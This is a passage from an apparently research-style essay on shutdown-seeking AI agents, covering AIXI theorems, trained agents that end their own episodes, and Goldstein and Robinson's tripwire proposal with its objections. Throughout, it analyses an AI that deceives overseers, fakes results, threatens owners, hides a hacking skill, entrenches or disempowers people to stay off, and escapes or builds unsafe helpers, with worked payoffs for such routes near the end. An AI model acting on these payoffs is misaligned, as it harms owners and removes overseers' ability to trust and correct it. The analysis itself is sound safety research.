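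Martin and colleagues call their proposal tentative and admit that an agent of this kind "will pose a safety risk in itself". They see giving the agent a relatively safe way to destroy itself as a significant design challenge. One difficulty is that every ending is worth the same 0, so a quiet power-off and an explosion that destroys the building score equally, and the agent prefers the explosion if it is one step quicker. The six-step limit also applies to shortcuts such as ruining the owner's laptop, so the tripwire could go off long before the robot can open the cupboard. Goldstein and Robinson, and later Conitzer, gave more attention to where the designers should put the exit.

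Martin and colleagues also caution that their agents are incomputable and that the agents people build may behave differently. The coffee robot calculation doesn't depend on AIXI, but it assumes that the robot knows how long the lock will take and that the switch will work.

### What a survivor learns about its exit

AIXI has to learn how dangerous its environment is, and it can't learn this from its own death. In *The Problem with AIXI*, Bensinger (2014) discusses an agent that might smash itself with an anvil. One remedy, which he attributes to Hutter, is for a person to reduce the agent's reward as it starts to lift the anvil. But Bensinger cautions that some dangers give no warning until it is too late.

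Theorem 10 shows that AIXI instead loses belief in a risky environment, relative to a safe version of it, as it survives. Martin and colleagues construct the safe version of any risky environment by scaling up its percept probabilities until they sum to 1. In the earlier example, 0.6 and 0.3 become 2/3 and 1/3. The safe version gives each percept a higher probability, so whichever one arrives, the ratio of the agent's belief in the risky version to its belief in the safe one falls to 0.9 times its previous value. No observation can raise this ratio, because only the agent's death would favour the risky version, and the agent cannot learn from its own death. If the agent starts with equal belief in both and survives 22 such steps, its belief in the risky version drops to about 9%.

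Theorem 11 extends this to the long run. AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step, given the actions it actually takes, falls towards 0 even if the true chance doesn't. To prove this, Martin and colleagues add up the squared differences between AIXI's predictions and those of the safe version over all time. The expected total is at most ln 2 times K, where K is the length of the shortest program that describes the safe version. Because the total is finite, the differences must shrink to 0. The chance of death in the safe version is 0, so AIXI's estimate must fall towards 0 too. However, with a constant 10% risk, only about a tenth of agents survive 22 steps. Hardly any therefore get near this limit, whereas Theorem 10 applies from the first step.

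AIXI's confidence that it will survive doesn't extend to dangers it has avoided. Martin and colleagues imagine an agent that can either take a perfectly safe action or jump off a cliff. With positive rewards, it never jumps, and its safe actions give it no evidence about the cliff, so it can go on believing that the jump would kill it.

This helps a tripwire that nobody has touched. A coffee robot that leaves the cupboard alone for years because the lock is too hard has no reason to become less confident that the switch works. But failed attempts are a problem, because each one lowers that confidence. Suppose the robot can now reach the switch, and each press takes one step and gives a reward of -1. The robot assigns probability 1/2 to the switch being good, meaning each press works half the time, and 1/2 to it being a dummy that never works. Its first press has a 1/4 chance of success. If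 that fails, its belief that the switch is good drops to 1/3, and the next press has a 1/6 chance. After a second failure, the belief drops to 1/5 and the chance to 1/10.

The robot then stops pressing the switch. A third press would bring a penalty of 1 straight away, plus an expected penalty of 0.9 × 0.9 × 5, or 4.05, for the work that follows if it fails. The total is 5.05, compared with 5 for going straight back to work. A good switch fails twice in a row a quarter of the time, and the robot then goes back to delivering coffee permanently. It could later become far more capable without setting off the tripwire, because it no longer thinks the switch is worth pressing. The robot's reasoning is sound, since two failures are evidence of a dummy, but any robot still running has seen only failures.

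Surviving other risks can have a similar effect. If the robot could crash at any moment while it works, each step it survives raises its belief in a world where nothing can end it, relative to one where both crashes and the switch can. AIXI also considers worlds where crashes can't end it but the switch can, so how much confidence it loses in the switch depends on the probability it first gave those worlds.

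Designers would therefore want a switch that works the first time, and they would have to be careful about testing it. If they let the robot switch itself off and then restart it with its memory intact, its history continues with another percept, and it learns that pressing the switch doesn't end anything.

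## Trained agents that learned to end their episodes

Unlike AIXI, a trained agent must learn by trial and error which actions bring reward, and it can get this wrong. Researchers have nevertheless seen trained agents end their own episodes, mostly in games and by accident.

### How a reward at the last step changes earlier ones

A training episode ends when the agent reaches a terminal state, such as a goal or a pit, or runs out of time. The training program then returns the agent to a starting position, and the agent keeps what it has learned.

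In Q-learning, a common training method, the program keeps an estimate of how much reward will follow each action in each state. After every step it calculates a target and moves the estimate part of the way towards it:

target = r + γ × (best estimate in the next state)

Here r is the reward for the step and γ is the discount on later rewards. No action follows a terminal state, so the program replaces the best estimate with 0. In *ReBound* (2026), a paper on driving agents, the formula multiplies that estimate by 1 − c. The value of c is 1 if the car has just crashed and 0 otherwise, so the target after a crash is r alone.

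*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) describes a teaching tool that displays these sums while an agent crosses a grid of 25 cells. The reward is 10 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for every other step, γ is 0.95, and each update moves an estimate 30% of the way to its target. If all estimates start at 0, the first step onto the goal raises the estimate for that step to 3. The next time the agent enters the cell it took that step from, the target is −0.1 + 0.95 × 3, or 2.75, and an estimate that is still 0 rises to about 0.8. Value spreads backwards from the goal in this way, one cell per visit.

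An agent can learn to end its own episode even though it takes no further steps afterwards, because the program uses the reward for the final step to adjust the policy for the next episode. If the only reward is R at the end, a step taken k steps earlier gets a credit of R × γ^k, where γ is the discount factor. *SLEA-RL* (2026) gives the same formula for language-model agents whose only reward depends on whether they completed the task. A coffee robot rewarded for pressing its switch would also learn the earlier steps of leaving the kitchen and walking to the cupboard.

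### A pit that pays

In Jueng's grid the goal is eight steps from the start and the nearest pit is four. Both end the episode. A pit normally costs 10, but users can change this, and Jueng tested what happens when falling in pays a reward R. Going straight to the pit is then worth

−0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) + 0.95³ × R,

or about 0.857 × R − 0.285. Going to the goal is worth 6.38, so the pit is the better choice only if R is above 7.774.

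With R at 20, the pit is worth 16.86, and the agent learned to go there in all ten training runs. It did the same in all ten runs with R at 5, although the pit is then worth only 4.0. In those runs it had found the pit first, and because the episode ended there, it rarely got far enough to learn what the goal was worth. Jueng at first thought the agent was exploiting a badly chosen reward, until a comparison with the best possible policy showed that it had failed to explore.

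An agent may quit every episode even when it would earn more reward by continuing. A shutdown-seeking agent with a secondary objective could fail in the same way. If it can shut itself down during training, it may never learn the task, so designers would probably have to block shutdown from the start.

### Quitting to avoid a cost

An agent can learn to end its episodes without being rewarded for it if continuing is penalized enough. In 2021, a wolf-and-sheep game became famous on the Chinese web for producing this behavior. According to *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, an issue of Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter based on Chinese press coverage, the wolf got 10 points for catching a sheep, lost 1 for running into a rock and lost 0.1 every second. After 20,000 rounds of training, it had learned to run into the rock and end its life.

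A wolf that never catches anything loses fewer points by hitting the rock than by continuing whenever more than ten seconds remain. Suppose 30 seconds remain and the wolf has a chance p of catching a sheep just before time runs out. Chasing is worth 10p − 3 and the rock is worth −1, so the wolf should chase if p is above 0.2. The designer blamed too little training, and the wolf did eventually learn to catch sheep. The story is second-hand, but it fits the arithmetic. This is the reverse of how a tripwire works, since the wolf quit while it was unskilled and worked once it had learned to hunt. That happened because the rock was always easy to reach and the sheep were hard to catch.

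Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found a less obvious version in agents that learn by imitating an expert. A second program, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a given step came from the expert, and the agent's reward depends on D. Researchers had used several formulas for this reward. All of them pay more for expert-like steps, but they differ in sign:

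| Reward for a step | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 |
| log D − log(1 − D) | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 |

The end of the episode counted as 0 in every case. Under the formula in the top row, an agent always earns more reward by staying alive, however badly it imitates the expert. To show this, Kostrikov and colleagues used an untrained discriminator that gave 0.5 for every step. The agent learned to keep going without learning anything from the expert, yet it still scored about 1,000 in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, roughly a third of the expert's score. The same formula failed completely on simulated robot-arm tasks that called for speed, even with 600 demonstrations, because it rewards an agent for taking longer.

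The formula in the bottom row can be positive or negative. Early in training, though, the discriminator easily distinguishes a clumsy agent from an expert, so D is low and most steps give the agent a negative reward. Kostrikov and colleagues write that agents then commonly finish the episode early instead of imitating the expert, but they don't report how many did. The designers hadn't added a reward for ending the episode, but they had left the end at 0 while the rewards for the steps before it fell below 0.

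They address this by also learning a reward for the terminal state, based on whether the expert's own runs end there. This reward serves the same purpose as the explicit death state in Martin and colleagues' model, but its value comes from demonstrations rather than the designers.

Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) found the same effect in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* while trying to train an agent to avoid fatal places without having to die in them first. They gave the agent a negative "fear" reward when its surroundings resembled a few stored examples of danger. If the fear was constant, it penalized the agent for staying alive, so ending the game became the best policy and episodes got shorter.

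### When an early end takes rewards away

An agent learns to avoid being stopped, rather than to seek it, if continuing the episode would earn it more reward. In an experiment in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert could end an episode with an emergency stop. The researchers attached no penalty to the stop, but the agent still learned to avoid it, because it could collect no more rewards once the episode was over. It focused so much on avoiding the stop that its success rate at the task collapsed. The researchers solved this by ending the episode but still counting the estimated value of the next state, as if the run had continued.

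This is a mild case of an agent learning to influence whether someone stops it. If each step had reduced the agent's reward, the same training would presumably have favored behavior that made the expert stop it.

Cullen and colleagues (2026), whose work Thorstad describes, train agents that collect coins on a grid and can step on buttons that make the game last longer. They train the agents to pick at random among the available game lengths and to collect as many coins as they can in the time that leaves, because an agent that fully did this would have no tendency to resist shutdown or to seek it. They score coin-collecting by dividing the agent's coins by the most it could have expected to collect in a game of that length. An agent that gets 2 out of 2 coins in short games and 4 out of 5 in long ones scores 0.9 if it plays each equally often.

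### Dying to get back to the start

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari video games, without using the score. The agents' reward was the prediction error of a built-in model, so they received more reward the worse it predicted what came next.

The researchers also removed the signal that marks the end of an episode, because it can reveal a game's goal. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, an agent that gets 1 point per step for being alive will score well without any reward for hitting bricks. Without the signal, death appeared only as a jump from one scene to another.

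The agents still avoided dying. Death returned them to the start of the game, where they earned little reward because they had seen it often enough to predict it well. Conitzer cites this as experimental support for the worry that advanced AI may resist shutdown. The support is fairly weak because the agents were avoiding a familiar scene. If every death had led to an unfamiliar level, the same reward would have encouraged them to die.

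Other researchers kept the signal and made it stronger. In *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017), agents learned Breakout and Seaquest better when the program treated each lost life as the end of an episode. The researchers found it hard to imagine a situation where losing a life would be the best policy.

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes a case that comes close to an agent learning to end its episodes. In the game Road Runner, where a coyote chases the player, agents learn to get killed at a precise moment on Level 1 and then repeat part of that level. They score more there than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master. Dying only prolongs the part of the game where they score the most, though people sometimes cite this as an agent choosing death. A person, and later a program trained on that person's decisions, blocked the fatal moves, but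 the agent got past an early version of the program by finding a new way to die.

Some deaths in the same study didn't increase the agent's reward. Saunders and colleagues trained another agent with a penalty for dying on Level 1 that was larger than anything it could earn in a game, but at random times it still got stuck in a policy of dying quickly. In Pong, they traced similar lapses to the agent forgetting what it had learned about the penalty. An agent that keeps ending its run may therefore have no incentive to do so.

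### Language models that choose when to stop

Language models routinely end their own training episodes. A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the episode is over when it produces a token that marks the end. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that this makes the length of an episode part of the policy, so training can change it. The ThinkPrune method gives no reward for answers over a length limit and lowers the limit each round. DAPO subtracts more from the reward the further an answer runs over the limit.

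*CaRT* (2025) covers models that learn to stop gathering information once they have enough. In a medical example, the model reads a growing conversation with a patient and decides at each step whether to continue. When it stops, a separate model gives a diagnosis. A correct diagnosis earns a reward, which shrinks by a factor of γ with each step.

Stopping has value for the model only because it submits the diagnosis. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.95 and the diagnosis has a 60% chance of being right now, or 70% after one more question. Asking is worth 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665, which is more than 0.60, so the model should continue. If another question would then raise the chance only from 70% to 72%, asking is worth 0.95 × 0.72 = 0.684, which is less than 0.70, so the model should stop.

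Models can also leave a task without any reward for leaving. *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful* (2025) describes two ways to allow this: adding a prompt instruction that lets the agent exit when it considers this necessary, or having the same underlying model check every few steps whether the agent should continue. This saves steps when the agent has finished or is repeating itself.

These methods teach or tell a model when to end a task, which is different from giving it shutdown as a goal. After the model ends an answer, it is still available for the next question.

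### Open exits and restarts

The pit and rock cases support the simplest prediction about shutdown-seeking agents, that they will shut down at the first opportunity. They are much weaker evidence about whether such agents would manipulate people, because these agents didn't need anyone's help to end their episodes. A person stood in the way in Road Runner, and another held the emergency stop in the 2026 experiment, but neither agent had a reason to persuade that person to switch it off.

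They are also poor evidence that a tripwire would work, because a tripwire needs a way to shut down that requires a dangerous skill. In both cases, quitting took less skill than doing the task. Jueng's agents could reach a pit in half the steps it took to reach the goal, and the wolf learned to end its episodes at a rock before it could reliably catch a sheep.

These agents also never faced a permanent end. A game-playing agent may die millions of times in training, and each time the program starts another episode. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls such interruptions suspensions, and argues that an agent that has experienced only suspensions needs some prior belief in a permanent end before it can reason about one. The program sets the value after the last step to 0 to leave the future out of the sum, so an agent trained to press its switch may have learned to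 want only the press itself.

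## Goldstein and Robinson's shutdown-seeking AI

The wolf in the Chinese game quit while it was unskilled and worked once it could hunt. The philosophers Goldstein and Robinson want a shutdown-seeking agent to work at first and quit once it has a dangerous skill, so they put its means of shutting down behind a barrier that takes such a skill to open. They posted a draft in May 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI safety, and *Philosophical Studies* published the finished paper online in 2024.

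### A button in a locked safe

Designers who worry that an agent will learn to hack could give it the goal of pressing a shutdown button, lock the button in a safe protected by cryptographic codes, and offer the agent access to the safe in exchange for completing tasks. If the agent can't hack, it has no better way to reach the button than doing the tasks. Once it learns to hack, it opens the safe and presses the button instead of using its skill against people.

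The terms of the offer affect how good at hacking the agent must be before it tries the codes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tasks take ten days, that each day's delay makes shutdown worth 1% less to the agent, and that it is 90% sure its owners will keep their promise. Working is then worth 0.9 × 0.99^10, or about 81% as much as immediate shutdown. If the owners would withdraw the offer after a failed break-in, the agent tries the codes only when it has a better than 81% chance of cracking them straight away. If the tasks take a hundred days, that threshold drops to about 33%. If a failed break-in has no consequences, the agent may as well try the codes every day before it starts work.

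Goldstein and Robinson want doing the tasks to be the agent's easiest path to shutdown, and any other path to require much greater ability. This makes the agent more useful but the tripwire less sensitive. With the ten-day offer, an agent that could crack the safe four times out of five would keep working, and its owners wouldn't learn that it could hack.

The same design works for other behaviors that designers fear. If they don't want the agent to get onto the internet, they can put the instructions for shutting down on a website. If they want a robot to stay in a room, they can put its shutdown button on the other side of the only door. They can also order an obedient agent not to shut down, so that it reaches its goal only if it learns to disobey. This last version is odd because an agent whose only goal is shutdown has no reason to follow the order. Its designers would have to build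 in obedience separately, as something the agent can't help.

In the draft, Goldstein and Robinson required that the agent be able to shut down "if, and only if" it develops a dangerous capability. The published version relaxes this, so that the barrier to shutdown should hold until the agent develops the capability and "ideally" no longer. An agent that shuts down too early is merely less useful, but too strong a barrier leaves a dangerous agent running.

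Goldstein and Robinson call their strategy "beneficial goal misalignment". A popular alternative is to give an AI a goal that matches people's own. Russell, for instance, proposes agents that aim to achieve people's goals but start out unsure what those goals are. Such a goal is hard to describe and reach, whereas shutdown is easy on both counts. Shutdown is probably of no use to anybody, so the designers make the agent do something useful before it can shut down.

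One reader of Goldstein and Robinson's draft pointed out that getting the agent to do useful work in exchange for shutdown still raises most of the standard alignment problems. A robot that fetches coffee to earn its shutdown aims only to meet the condition for being shut down. If its owner judges the work by counting cups, it may deliver a hundred cups of cold coffee. The reader thought the real advantage of a shutdown goal lay in what the agent does once it becomes powerful.

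### "Shut down if you can"

An agent whose goal is to shut down has a reason to develop any dangerous capability it needs to do so. In a footnote to the draft, Goldstein and Robinson suggest a conditional goal that would remove this reason. The agent's goal would be to shut down if it develops the dangerous capability or, more briefly, to shut down if it can. On their reading, the agent can succeed either by failing to develop the capability or by shutting down.

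| Outcome | Meets the plain shutdown goal | Meets the conditional goal |
|---|---|---|
| Can't hack, stays on | No | Yes |
| Can hack, stays on | No | No |
| Can hack, shuts down | Yes | Yes |

The important difference is in the first row, where an agent with the conditional goal has already succeeded because it can't hack. It has nothing to gain from learning to hack, but it has nothing to gain from working either, because it doesn't need the shutdown its owners are offering. To have a reason to work, it would need a secondary goal, such as caring about the coffee itself. It would then also have a reason to avoid learning to hack, because if it learned, it would have to shut down and abandon the coffee.

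Goldstein and Robinson say that a reward with this conditional structure is hard to design. The trainer would have to reward the agent in the first row and not the one in the second, but the two look the same from the outside because both leave the safe alone. So an agent that hid its hacking skill would earn the same reward as one that had none.

Goldstein and Robinson leave the conditional goal out of the published paper and answer the worry in other ways. They argue that an agent that learns to hack is in some sense not dangerous if it will use the skill only to shut down. They also doubt that it would be more motivated to learn hacking than other agents, because hacking helps with most goals. The first argument holds only if the agent practises on the safe and not on other people's computers. The second relies on instrumental convergence and understates how specific the incentive is.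 For most agents hacking is one useful skill among many, but for this one it is one of only two known routes to its only goal.

### Defining shutdown

Goldstein and Robinson claim as a first benefit that shutdown is easier to define than human flourishing. For example, an agent that monitors its own computing could have the goal of bringing its usage below a threshold. Designers could try to teach this goal by rewarding the agent for pressing a shutdown button during training, though it might come to care about pressing the button instead of shutting down.

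The same goal would also work for every job, whereas a safe goal for making paperclips wouldn't help anyone who wanted an agent to run a business or write code. An agent whose main goal is shutdown could do any of these jobs in exchange for being shut down, and each user could have a separate shutdown command.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who commented on Goldstein and Robinson's draft, thought its definition of shutdown fails for agents like AutoGPT, a program that repeatedly calls a language model to work through a task. Such an agent might count as off when one call ends, when no copy is running, or only when someone has erased the model from every computer that holds it. Goldstein replied that for agents that keep a written record of their experiences, shutdown could mean adding nothing more to that record. Gwern answered that an agent could stop adding to the record and keep the same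 notes in working memory, or continue acting on the notes it already had.

The computing threshold has a similar gap, since an agent can cut its usage on its original machine to zero by moving to a rented server. Shutdown is still easier to define than human flourishing. A workable definition may well exist for a program that can't leave its machine, but designers need the tripwire most for agents that can.

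### Making sure of it beforehand

The second benefit concerns what an agent does after it reaches its goal. An agent whose only goal is to make at least a thousand paperclips might have made a million and be 99.999% sure that it has succeeded. It would still prefer to be 99.9999% sure, so it would make more paperclips or look for better ways to count them. Goldstein and Robinson call this entrenchment, and they worry that the agent would use up resources until it was competing with humanity.

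Goldstein and Robinson derive the overproduction of paperclips from three assumptions: the agent maximizes expected utility, it never assigns zero probability to anything that might be true, and it gets utility only from reaching or exceeding its goal. A goal of exactly a thousand paperclips would end the overproduction, though the agent might keep recounting them. A deadline also helps, unless the agent is unsure of the date.

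An agent can entrench only before it shuts down. It also can't wrongly believe that it has shut down. Goldstein and Robinson base this on Descartes's argument that anything that thinks can be certain it exists.

Goldstein and Robinson consider one reason the agent might try to take over. If a failed attempt to shut down would stop it from ever trying again, it might first take power away from people. They reply that people might block a takeover, so the agent does better by just trying the button. They add a reviewer's suggestion that people who noticed a takeover attempt could let the agent shut down at once. Their reply is good if the agent cares only about reaching the off state, because if the button works 99% of the time, a takeover plan would have to be even more reliable to be the better choice.

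The reply is weaker if the agent also wants to stay off. Another reader of the draft objected that such an agent has an incentive to disempower humanity permanently before it shuts down, because people might otherwise revive it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that people will restart the agent. It has a plan to prevent this that is 95% likely to work, but if the plan fails, the agent will be left running permanently. Pressing the button immediately gives the agent an 80% chance of staying off, while carrying out the plan first gives it a 95% chance. If the chance of a restart is only 1%, pressing the button immediately gives it a 99% chance, so it has no reason to try the plan.

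In general, this agent presses the button at once if a restart is less likely than the failure of its plan. More capable agents' plans fail less often, so the reply offers the least protection against the agents people have most reason to fear. Restarts are also part of the proposal, as Goldstein and Robinson count it as an advantage that people can adjust the environment after a shutdown and start a new version. Whether this matters to the agent depends on whether it regards the new version as itself.

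Impatience reduces the danger. If each day's delay reduces the value of shutdown to the agent by 10%, a plan that takes one day is worth 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.86, and the agent still prefers it to pressing straight away. But one that takes two days is worth only 0.77. However, impatience also gave the coffee robot more reason to ruin the laptop, so designers can't simply increase it.

An agent that wants only a temporary shutdown might first set up cyber defenses to stop people from disabling it permanently while it is off, especially if it wants to make paperclips afterwards. Goldstein and Robinson therefore suggest that permanent shutdown may be the safer goal. Slime Mold Time Mold reaches the same conclusion in *A Stupid Idea for AI Alignment* (2026), a blog post that proposes much the same kind of agent. An agent that wanted undisturbed sleep might build robotic guards and kill everyone who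 could wake it, while one that wanted to die would not need to.

The comparison with death is misleading, though, because anyone with a saved copy of a program can run it again. An agent that wants to be off for good therefore has at least as much reason to worry about people as one that wants to sleep.

Another reader of Goldstein and Robinson's draft said the agent would instead have to want to be off without caring whether somebody turns it on again or whether it then goes off a second time. This removes both reasons to prepare. Training could easily miss this goal and produce an agent that wants as many shutdowns as possible, which would try to control the on switch as well as the off switch. Goldstein and Robinson list that mistake among the dangers, and think such an agent would be particularly likely to entrench itself.

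### Copies and helpers

An agent that wants to be shut down must have some idea of what counts as itself. Goldstein and Robinson describe several such ideas that would cause trouble. An agent might believe that splitting into two is a kind of death, and could therefore copy itself as a way of shutting down. It might believe that it ceases to exist every time it changes. A reviewer suggested the most dangerous case, an agent that regards all its copies and similar versions as itself and tries to destroy the whole world so that none of them can ever run. Goldstein and Robinson say it will be important that the agent not develop such ideas, but they don't say how to prevent it.

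Slime Mold Time Mold isn't worried about copies, because they would want to die too. This is true of exact copies, but if the agent makes an altered version of itself without the shutdown goal and regards it as a different agent, it has no reason to switch that version off. Gwern added that versions without the goal would outlast the others, and that users would try hard to remove the goal. He also doubted that there is any fact about which versions count as the same agent. Designers could define "itself" as whatever would do harm if left running, but he thought that anyone able to teach an agent this definition would already have solved a much harder problem.

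A similar problem arises if a shutdown-seeking agent builds helpers that don't want to shut down. For example, an agent that will be shut down only after it has produced enough paperclips might build other agents to handle parts of the production. Goldstein and Robinson reply that the agent would be in the same position as human designers, because its helpers could also learn the wrong goal or pursue the right one badly. It would therefore want safe helpers, and giving them a shutdown goal is a general way to make them safe.

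This reply assumes that the agent cares what its helpers do after it shuts down. Human designers face the consequences of what they build, but this agent expects to have shut down by then. It has reason to avoid building a helper that might prevent its shutdown, but no reason to avoid building one that causes trouble afterward. A reader of the draft described how an agent could build a research assistant for its owners and keep it under control long enough to pass their checks. The agent then shuts down, and the assistant starts working on its escape.

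### When the safe stays closed

Goldstein and Robinson think the third benefit, the tripwire, may be the biggest, because people who release a capable agent wouldn't have to keep checking it for dangerous skills.

Goldstein and Robinson admit that the goal of being shut down doesn't help with two kinds of failure. One is the treacherous turn, in which a dangerous agent realizes it is being tested and imitates a safe one until its designers release it. The other is a spontaneous change of desire. People sometimes lose a desire on a whim or work to get rid of one, as when they fight an addiction, and an agent might lose its desire for shutdown in the same way.

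In both cases the released agent doesn't want the button, so it leaves the safe closed no matter how good it gets at hacking. An open safe is strong evidence that the agent can hack, but a closed safe could mean that the agent can't open it, finds the tasks easier, or wants something else.

Slime Mold Time Mold proposes checking that an agent has the shutdown goal by giving it a chance to shut itself down and seeing whether it does. This would expose an agent that had lost the goal and didn't suspect a test, but not a deceptive agent that expected its designers to restart and release it, because that agent could shut itself down and lose very little.

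### Giving up corrigibility

Goldstein and Robinson accept that their agent may not be corrigible, since it may resist losing its shutdown goal. They argue that it can still be safe because it will let people shut it down.

This works if people correct the agent while it is off and can't resist. But an agent that wants to stay off, and knows that its makers plan to restart it with new goals, again has to weigh accepting the restart against trying to prevent it. Goldstein and Robinson's proposal can therefore do without corrigibility only if the agent doesn't care what happens to it after shutdown.

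In return, Goldstein and Robinson get a goal that doesn't need fine adjustment, because an agent with only one goal has nothing to balance. They expect a simple reward for shutdown to be considerably easier to build into an AI than the exact balance that utility indifference requires.

### Meeseeks and useless boxes

Other people had the same idea at about the same time. Zhang (2023) proposed it on LessWrong in *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire*, twelve days before the draft appeared, according to the dates in LessWrong's *Tripwire*, an index of posts. In the cartoon *Rick and Morty*, Meeseeks are creatures that exist to perform a single task, find existence painful and vanish once they finish.

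Zhang's agent cares about its task as well as its shutdown, but ranks shutdown higher, and it shuts down by solving a puzzle instead of opening a safe. A general puzzle would limit how capable the agent could become before it shut down. For an agent that is supposed to think about only one field, the puzzle could lie slightly outside that field. A third kind of puzzle would be visible only to an agent that understood its own situation. Zhang recommends making the puzzles too easy rather than too hard, but fears that any puzzle may be either so easy that every useful agent solves it or so hard that only an agent already out of control can. A puzzle outside the agent's field would also encourage it to think beyond that field, which the designers wanted to discourage.

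One commenter doubted that the agent would work in order to be shut down. The commenter argued that the agent would rather not exist, and that people create it only because they expect it to work. If it is the kind of agent that refuses to work, nobody has a reason to create it, so refusing gets it what it wants. Zhang answered that the tripwire should already have shut down an agent capable of such reasoning, and that designers could perhaps make the agent value having been created. The commenter objected that each fix assumes more control over the agent's goals, and that designers with that much control could simply make the task they wanted done its goal.

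The answer depends on whether shutdown is an unusually easy goal to instil. Zhang suspected that it is but didn't claim to have shown it. The commenter saw slightly more promise in using the goal purely as a fire alarm. Designers would train a series of increasingly capable systems that wanted only to shut down, and when one succeeded, they would stop experimenting with systems above that level. This version gets no work out of the agent, but Zhang agreed that it needs fewer assumptions.

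*Self-shutdown AI*, which won an honorable mention in the AI Alignment Awards contest, uses a written prompt to give an agent the goal of getting shut down as soon as possible. The agent works in a closed computing environment, where its job is to write a program that designs proteins. According to the prompt, it can get shut down by submitting a working solution, contacting people willing to shut it down, pressing a red button, or sending one request to a particular internet address. If it escapes onto the internet, sending that request is quicker than gathering resources or defending itself, and its owners can then look for the hole it escaped through. According to the proposal, this could fail if the agent builds a second AI to ask how to get shut down, decides to gather resources before thinking about shutdown, or ignores the prompt.

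According to Slime Mold Time Mold, this kind of bargain requires the agent to find the task easier than killing itself, and killing itself easier than killing people. Designers would have to get this order right without fully knowing the agent's abilities, since the tripwire is meant to reveal them.

A LessWrong post from November 2023, "'Useless Box' AGI", shares its name with a toy box that has a switch on the outside. When somebody turns the switch on, an arm comes out and turns it off. A reader of *Self-shutdown AI* warned that an intelligent useless box would also destroy itself and anything that could re-create it.

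### Creating something that wants to end

Zhang also lists the moral problem that an agent with feelings could suffer from wanting not to exist. A commenter said that creating such a mind might be like creating someone in constant extreme suffering. Zhang thought this intuition came mostly from the comparison with suicidal people, and that wanting to be off was probably not fundamentally different from any other unsatisfied goal.

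Even if Zhang is right, the unfriendly environment works by keeping the agent from reaching its goal. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say in *AI Wellbeing* that frustrated desires can make a being's life worse. If this applies to a shutdown-seeking agent, its designers could be making its life worse by frustrating its only final desire for as long as it works for them. Ending an AI may not be morally trivial either. In *Claude's Right to Die?*, Goldstein and Lederman (2025) criticize the AI company Anthropic for letting its chatbot Claude leave distressing conversations, on the grounds that this could be like unintended suicide.

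Philosophers have also objected to AI servants that are content with their work. Bales (2024) argues in *Against Willing Servitude* that designing AIs with moral status to serve people willingly would violate their autonomy. In *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*, Schwitzgebel (2025) opposes building obedience to human interests into any AI whose moral standing is similar to a person's. A shutdown-seeking agent isn't a willing servant, because it works only in order to be shut down. But its designers would still have chosen its main desire for their own convenience, and would then make it work to satisfy that desire.

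## When the agent needs people to switch it off

An agent whose shutdown button is locked in a safe can try to open the safe without involving its owners. If the owners hold the only button, the agent can reach shutdown only by influencing their decision. Goldstein and Robinson point out that one of their own designs has this problem. When their obedient agent is ordered not to shut down, it has an incentive to manipulate its owners into letting it. Theorem 2 in *Corrigibility* had already established that a large enough payoff for shutdown makes manipulation worthwhile, but it doesn't cover what form the manipulation would take or what owners could do about it.

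### Work, deception, misbehavior and threats

The agent can do the work its owners want in return for the promised shutdown that Conitzer describes. This motivates the agent only if it believes the promise, and the owners of a useful agent have a reason to break it. For example, the owner of a robot that has just delivered a hundred cups of coffee on time would want to keep it running so that it can deliver more.

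The agent can also deceive its owners. They will press the button when they believe the work is finished, so the agent only has to convince them that it is. Goldstein and Robinson mention a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to pick up a ball but instead learned to hover its hand in front of the ball, which fooled the people judging it into thinking it had succeeded. An agent that expects to be off before anyone checks the work has little reason to care whether the work was done properly.

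Misbehavior requires no deception. An agent whose job is to draw cute animals might produce disturbing pictures until somebody turns it off.

Finally, the agent can threaten to do harm if its owners leave it on. Unlike with misbehavior, nobody gets hurt if the owners give in early enough.

### A model of the agent's choice

The figures in this table are invented. The agent discounts shutdown by 1% per step, so a route that takes n steps and works with probability p is worth p × 0.99^n. The agent gets one attempt, and if that fails, it stays on for good.

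| Route | Steps | Chance that the owners switch it off | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the task | 100 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Fake the result | 20 | 0.6 | 0.49 |
| Alarm the owners | 5 | 0.9 | 0.86 |
| Threaten them | 1 | 0.7 | 0.69 |

Completing the task is the most reliable route to shutdown, but the agent ranks it last because it takes so long. Even a completely reliable promise would raise the task's value only to 0.37. If the task took ten steps or fewer, the agent would prefer it to alarming anyone. A reader of Goldstein and Robinson's draft likewise thought the problem might be minor for small, easy tasks. But for the jobs people most want from a very capable AI, such as automating safety research, the reader thought it far easier to fail catastrophically and get switched off than to succeed.

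The owners could respond to misbehavior by making the agent wait. If they switch it off only after a further D steps, alarming them is worth 0.9 × 0.99^(5 + D), which drops below the value of the task once D reaches 90. More generally, suppose the task takes T steps and leads to shutdown with probability p, while misbehavior takes m steps and works with probability q. With a discount factor of γ, the delay has to be longer than

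T − m + ln(p / q) / ln γ.

In this case that is 100 − 5 − 5.4, or 89.6. Every extra step of work adds a step to the delay, so a task of 1,000 steps needs a delay of 990. If an agent with a year's work misbehaved on its first day, it would have to wait nearly a year.

The agent must also believe that its owners will stick to the delay. They will be alarmed, and people alarmed by a machine tend to switch it off. If the agent thinks there is more than about a 41% chance that they will do so early, no delay is long enough, because 41% of 0.86 is more than the task is worth.

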